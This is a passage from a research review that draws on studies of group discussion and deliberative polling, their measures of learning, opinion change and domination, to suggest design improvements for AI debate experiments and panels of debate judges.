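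Debaters also don't need to agree, so they avoid the consensus-building that made chat so slow. But the judge still has to keep track of which claim each reply addresses. In OpenAI's trials with human debaters, judges struggled to follow which objections were still open, much as the chat groups lost track of their criteria. A table of claims and replies, updated after each speech, might help the judge, just as a shared spreadsheet might have helped those groups.

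The research on groups applies most directly to panels of judges. Discussion solves a hidden profile because the members know different things. Judges who have all read the same transcript have few private facts to pool, which may be one reason the human panels in Carro and colleagues' study did not become more accurate. Discussion might help more if the judges had different expertise or had each checked a different part of the debate. They would then face the same difficulty as the groups in these experiments, and each judge would need to report what they had found, not only which side they favoured.

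## What deliberative polls show about structured discussion

A deliberative poll is meant to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to learn about it. Participants receive the same briefing, talk in moderated groups and then give their opinions privately, without having to agree. Groups in hidden-profile experiments, by contrast, have to agree on an answer, and nobody makes sure that they discuss all the relevant facts. James Fishkin, the political scientist who holds the trademark on the name "deliberative poll", has co-written much of the research on the method.

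### How a deliberative poll works

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the population and survey its opinions, often with a short test of factual knowledge.
2. They invite people from the sample to an event, usually for a fee, and send them a briefing with arguments for and against each policy.
3. They assign the participants at random to small groups. A trained moderator encourages everyone to speak but does not ask the group to reach a decision.
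4. Each group prepares questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. The groups hear the answers together, and may alternate several times between small groups and panels.
5. Participants answer the original questions again in a confidential questionnaire.

Many polls also survey a control group of people who did not take part, because the news may change opinions in the meantime.

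The two main results of a deliberative poll are how much participants learned and how far their opinions moved. Researchers often put opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and distinguish net change, the movement of the average, from gross change, the average distance individuals move. If half the participants move up by 0.2 and the other half move down by 0.2, the gross change is 0.2 and the net change is zero. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, reports an average gross change of 0.203 and an average net change of 0.092 across 21 polls, so many individual changes cancelled out.

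Neither result shows whether participants reached the right conclusion. Luskin, Sood and colleagues define the quality of an opinion as

α = 1 − |A − A*|

where A is the person's opinion and A* is the opinion that the same person would hold with unlimited information and time to think. Suppose someone's support for foreign aid rises from 0.3 to 0.4. This is an improvement if A* is 0.5 and a mistake if A* is 0.2, but nobody knows A*.

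Knowledge questions in deliberative polls have right answers, but they test facts rather than the decision itself. A participant may learn that foreign aid is about 1% of the US federal budget and still have to decide whether that is too little. Similarly, the judge of an AI debate can learn several true facts and give the wrong verdict because neither debater mentioned the decisive one.

### Parallel polls on foreign policy

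*Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy* (Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar, 2004) compares a face-to-face deliberative poll with the first online one. Both took place shortly before the Iraq war and used the same briefing, which covered military intervention, trade, aid, democracy and the environment. The online participants talked by voice and requested the microphone to speak. The researchers chose voice over text because they feared that reading and typing would discourage less literate people.

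| | Face to face | Online |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis of opinion change | 340 | 245 |
| Small groups | 24 | 15 |
| Schedule | One weekend in Philadelphia | Two one-hour sessions a week for four weeks |
| Knowledge questions right before | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| Knowledge questions right after | 46.7% | 40.6% |
| Opinion measures with a significant change | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Change in support for spending on foreign aid | +0.246 | +0.098 |

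Participants in both polls learned something, but those who met in person learned about three times as much. The in-person participants also had a larger lead over their control group on seven shared questions, 14.6 percentage points compared with the online participants' lead of 6.3 points over theirs. Opinions in the two polls moved significantly in the same direction on four of the nine measures and never in opposite directions.

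The medium is only one possible reason the effects were larger in person. The in-person weekend allowed longer sessions than the eight separate hours online, and conversation over meals. The experts and most of the moderators were also different. The online participants came from an existing survey panel and started with much less support for spending on foreign aid (0.31 compared with 0.48). Participants were not randomly assigned to a format.

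The researchers also tested whether participants changed their opinions because they knew more or because they were conforming to their group. They used the equation

P₂ − P₁ = γ₀ + γ₁I₂ + γ₂(P₁ − G₁) + u

P₁ and P₂ are a participant's opinions before and after, I₂ is the participant's final knowledge, G₁ is the average initial opinion of the rest of the group, and u is the part the equation doesn't explain. A negative γ₂ means people tended to move towards their group. γ₂ was negative and significant on all nine issues in both polls, which looks like strong evidence of conformity.

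Most of that evidence disappeared in a second analysis. People who give an unusually extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has influenced them. When the researchers entered P₁ and G₁ separately, the group's initial opinion had a significant effect on only one of the nine issues online and on none face to face. Knowledge helped predict the change on five of the six issues on which average opinion had moved online, but on only one of seven face to face. The researchers suspect that the looming war dominated the face-to-face discussions, and few of the knowledge questions were about it.

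### A laboratory comparison with text chat

*Online vs. Face-to-Face Deliberation* (Min, 2007, *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*) kept more conditions the same. Min randomly assigned 81 students to a face-to-face discussion, a text chat or a control group. The discussion groups had seven to ten members and discussed for 90 minutes whether students should be allowed to carry concealed handguns on campus. Each discussion group had the same moderator and the same arguments for and against.

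Afterwards, the face-to-face students averaged 5.7 correct answers to seven factual questions and the chat students 5.8, compared with 3.9 in the control group. Using text therefore did not hinder learning, at least for students. But the control group had not read the arguments, so reading alone could have produced the gain. Both formats were also live, so the study did not test delayed messages, which are better for conveying information according to media synchronicity theory.

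Average opinion hardly changed. Most students had already strongly opposed the proposal, so there was little room for them to become more opposed. Only 13 of the 51 who took part in a discussion changed their answer, and most of those took a stronger position on the same side. Chat participants rated respect for differing views lower than face-to-face participants did (5.0 out of 7, compared with 6.2), and Min noticed more heated exchanges in the chat transcripts.

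### Separating the briefing from the discussion

Participants in a deliberative poll read a briefing, anticipate the event, talk to strangers and hear experts. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) separated the effect of the formal sessions from that of the rest. Their poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, covered the future of the local airport and whether towns should share the property tax from new commercial development. Half the groups discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first. Everyone filled in a questionnaire between the two sessions.

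At that point, all participants had received the briefing on both issues, but each had attended a session on only one. If opinions on tax sharing had changed equally in both halves, the sessions could not have been the cause. *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary of the experiment by J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, reports a dramatic shift in opinions on tax sharing among people who had discussed it and none among those who had not.

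The session on the airport had only a slight effect. People had probably already heard most of the arguments, because the region's most popular daily newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport in the preceding year, whereas it had mentioned tax sharing only seven times. Seven other polls show the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.61 between participants' initial knowledge and the size of the net change in opinion. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that AI debate helps judges most when it gives them new information.

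Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, tested the effect of a briefing on its own. After the discovery of large gas reserves in Tanzania, they surveyed a national sample of 2,000 adults about how the country should use the revenue. Some people only watched a documentary about natural gas, while others watched it and then spent two days in small groups and in sessions with experts.

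The two treatments increased knowledge by about the same amount, but the documentary alone had no detectable effect on any of the opinion measures. The second treatment sharply reduced support for paying gas revenue directly to households, for example, and increased support for independent oversight.

Neither experiment shows how much of the change came from participants talking to one another. In New Haven and Tanzania, participants also questioned experts, who could supply facts and arguments missing from the briefing. A test based on the documentary's content might not detect these. Comparison with a group that met the experts but had no discussion would separate the effect of discussion from that of the experts.

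The Tanzanian result also shows why measuring opinion change is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. Adding arguments to the quotations made Khan and colleagues' model judges less accurate, but the arguments could have looked useful if the experiment had recorded only how much the judges changed their opinions.

### Good arguments or dominant speakers

If discussion changes opinions without adding measurable knowledge, participants may have weighed the arguments, or they may have deferred to confident people. Sandefur and colleagues describe two common worries about discussion. Men and richer or better-educated people may impose their views, and the group may move further in the direction it already favoured, a worry the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed.

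Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for these patterns in 372 small groups with 5,736 participants. Because each group discussed several issues, they had 2,601 combinations of group and issue. They measured domination as

D = (Ā₂ − Ā₁) × R

where Ā₁ and Ā₂ are the group's average opinion before and after. R is 1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below it. Suppose a group starts at 0.50 and its men at 0.60. If the group ends at 0.55, D is +0.05, and if it ends at 0.45, D is −0.05. The researchers calculated D separately for sex, education and income, and for the three combined.

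| Measure | Meaning of a positive value | Average | Share of cases with a positive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Opinions within the group become more alike | +0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | The group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | The group's average moves towards the advantaged members' initial opinion | −0.015 to +0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

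All these averages are close to zero. Groups became slightly more uniform, but more often than not they moved away from the nearer extreme and from the initial opinion of their advantaged members. When members were divided by sex, education or income, the two sides moved towards each other, and the advantaged side moved slightly further. Sandefur and colleagues likewise found no drift towards the views of men, identifiable social classes, the initial majority or the group's facilitator.

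Luskin, Sood and colleagues take the small averages as a sign that participants weighed the merits. But random changes of opinion would also average out to about zero, and strong domination in some groups could cancel the opposite in others. The measure of domination also depends on sex, education and income, so it would miss a forceful speaker who had none of these advantages.

Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, studied what participants said to each other in an online poll on the 2004 US primaries, where they could hear but not see one another. Human coders rated how well each statement was justified and noted whether the speaker was answering a particular person or addressing the whole group. Of the 2,332 statements about the issues, 821 were directed at one person. Nearly 90% of those gave some justification, compared with 69% of statements to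 the group.

Participants tended to move towards the views of people who had given them reasons. On a five-point scale, each justified statement from a more liberal participant was associated with a shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points in the liberal direction. Statements from more conservative participants were associated with shifts of 0.06 to 0.10 points in the conservative direction on three of the four issues. Knowledge gains did not predict opinion change, and statements from better-educated speakers had no special effect.

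These results are encouraging but do not show that the better argument won. The analysis counted only justified statements, so it did not compare them with unjustified ones. Too few justifications were very weak or very strong to tell whether quality made a difference. The coders did not check whether the reasons were true. Westwood used speakers' survey answers to infer which side they were arguing for. Participants also chose whom to address, and may have picked people who already seemed open to persuasion.

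### What critics still dispute

*The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) is the most direct challenge. In 2009, 348 people from across the European Union spent three days near Brussels discussing immigration and climate change, with interpreters. They became more liberal on immigration, greener, and more favourable to the EU, which was not one of the two topics. A control group of 729 people did not change in the same way.

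Sanders tested five explanations for the changes in participants' opinions: the kind of people who attend, knowledge gains, the quality of the discussion, pressure to conform, and the influence of experts and other people at the event. None explained the changes satisfactorily. Some of the measures were indirect and could have missed a real cause. For discussion quality, for example, Sanders had to rely on participants' own ratings. Even so, a method that reliably changes opinions for unknown reasons is hard to recommend as a way of finding the truth.

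The evidence also conflicts on whether knowledge is linked to opinion change. Luskin and Fishkin, in *Deliberation and Learning*, report that the people who know most at the end of a poll often account for a disproportionate share of the net change in opinion. Westwood found no such link in the 2004 poll and attributes this to its focus on well-known partisan issues, such as Iraq and free trade, when most polls cover obscure subjects. The New Haven experiment fits this explanation, because its sessions had little effect on opinions about the familiar issue.

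Defenders of deliberative polls argue that the design limits conformity. Participants do not have to agree, never vote by a show of hands and answer the final questions in private. Juries and citizens' panels that have to reach a verdict give people more reason to conform. Sandefur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe in which group leaders largely determined the outcome. To prevent this in their own poll, they told facilitators to stay mostly passive. The defenders' argument is plausible, but Luskin, Sood and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on what each design feature contributes.

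A slanted briefing is harder to rule out. It could move every group in the same direction without domination or polarisation inside the groups, and comparing participants with a control group would not reveal the slant. Organisers can ask opposing sides to check the material, but if the question has no known answer, they cannot test whether the result is right.

### Moderation by software

Human moderators are expensive and differ in how they run a discussion. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform replaces them with software for video meetings of about ten people. Participants join a queue to speak and get 45 seconds per turn, enough for about 110 words at an ordinary speaking pace. The software prompts people who have been silent and intervenes when someone is uncivil. Before the group moves on, the software asks members whether they have covered the arguments on both sides. It also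 helps them choose two questions for the experts.

In 2021, 962 Americans used the platform in 104 groups to discuss climate and energy policy. Opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 proposals, mostly in favour of doing more about climate change. On many proposals, support among Republicans rose from around 35% to 55% or more, while Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants. A control group of 661 people showed little change on the most divisive questions. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human moderators.

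The poll shows that software can run an orderly discussion on a large scale, and that participants' opinions change when it does. The poll did not compare the software with human moderators on the same topic, or 45-second turns with longer ones, so the effect of the timed turns is unknown.

### Lessons for the design of AI debates

A balanced briefing could give the judge of an AI debate some background before the debate starts. But if a model writes the briefing unopposed, the model's mistakes reach the judge much as a consultant's would. Letting both debaters challenge the briefing would reduce this risk. To test whether the debate adds anything, researchers could give some judges only the briefing and others the briefing followed by the debate, as in Tanzania, and score both groups' verdicts against known answers.

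Most debate protocols already give the two sides equal space, so equal time may be more useful for a panel of judges who discuss a debate, where one talkative member could otherwise dominate. Panel members could also record their verdicts privately, as participants in deliberative polls do. As a last check before the verdict, a protocol could ask even a single judge the platform's question about whether both sides have been covered.

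The most useful thing to borrow may be the test of knowledge before and after. Experiments on AI debate usually record only the verdict, and sometimes the judge's confidence. A few factual questions about the source or the problem would help explain why the verdict changed:

| | Judges know more after the debate | Judges know no more after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts become more accurate | The debate may have conveyed useful evidence | Judges may be deferring to the side that sounds more credible |
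| Verdicts do not become more accurate | Judges may have learned true but misleading facts, or failed to see what follows from them | The debate conveyed little that the test could detect |

The researchers would have to write the questions before seeing the speeches and include facts that are awkward for each side. Otherwise the test would mostly measure what the debaters chose to mention. Testing judges before the debate could also show them what to look for. Min avoided this problem by testing knowledge only afterwards and comparing the scores with a control group's. Researchers could do the same, using judges who have not yet read the debate as the control group.
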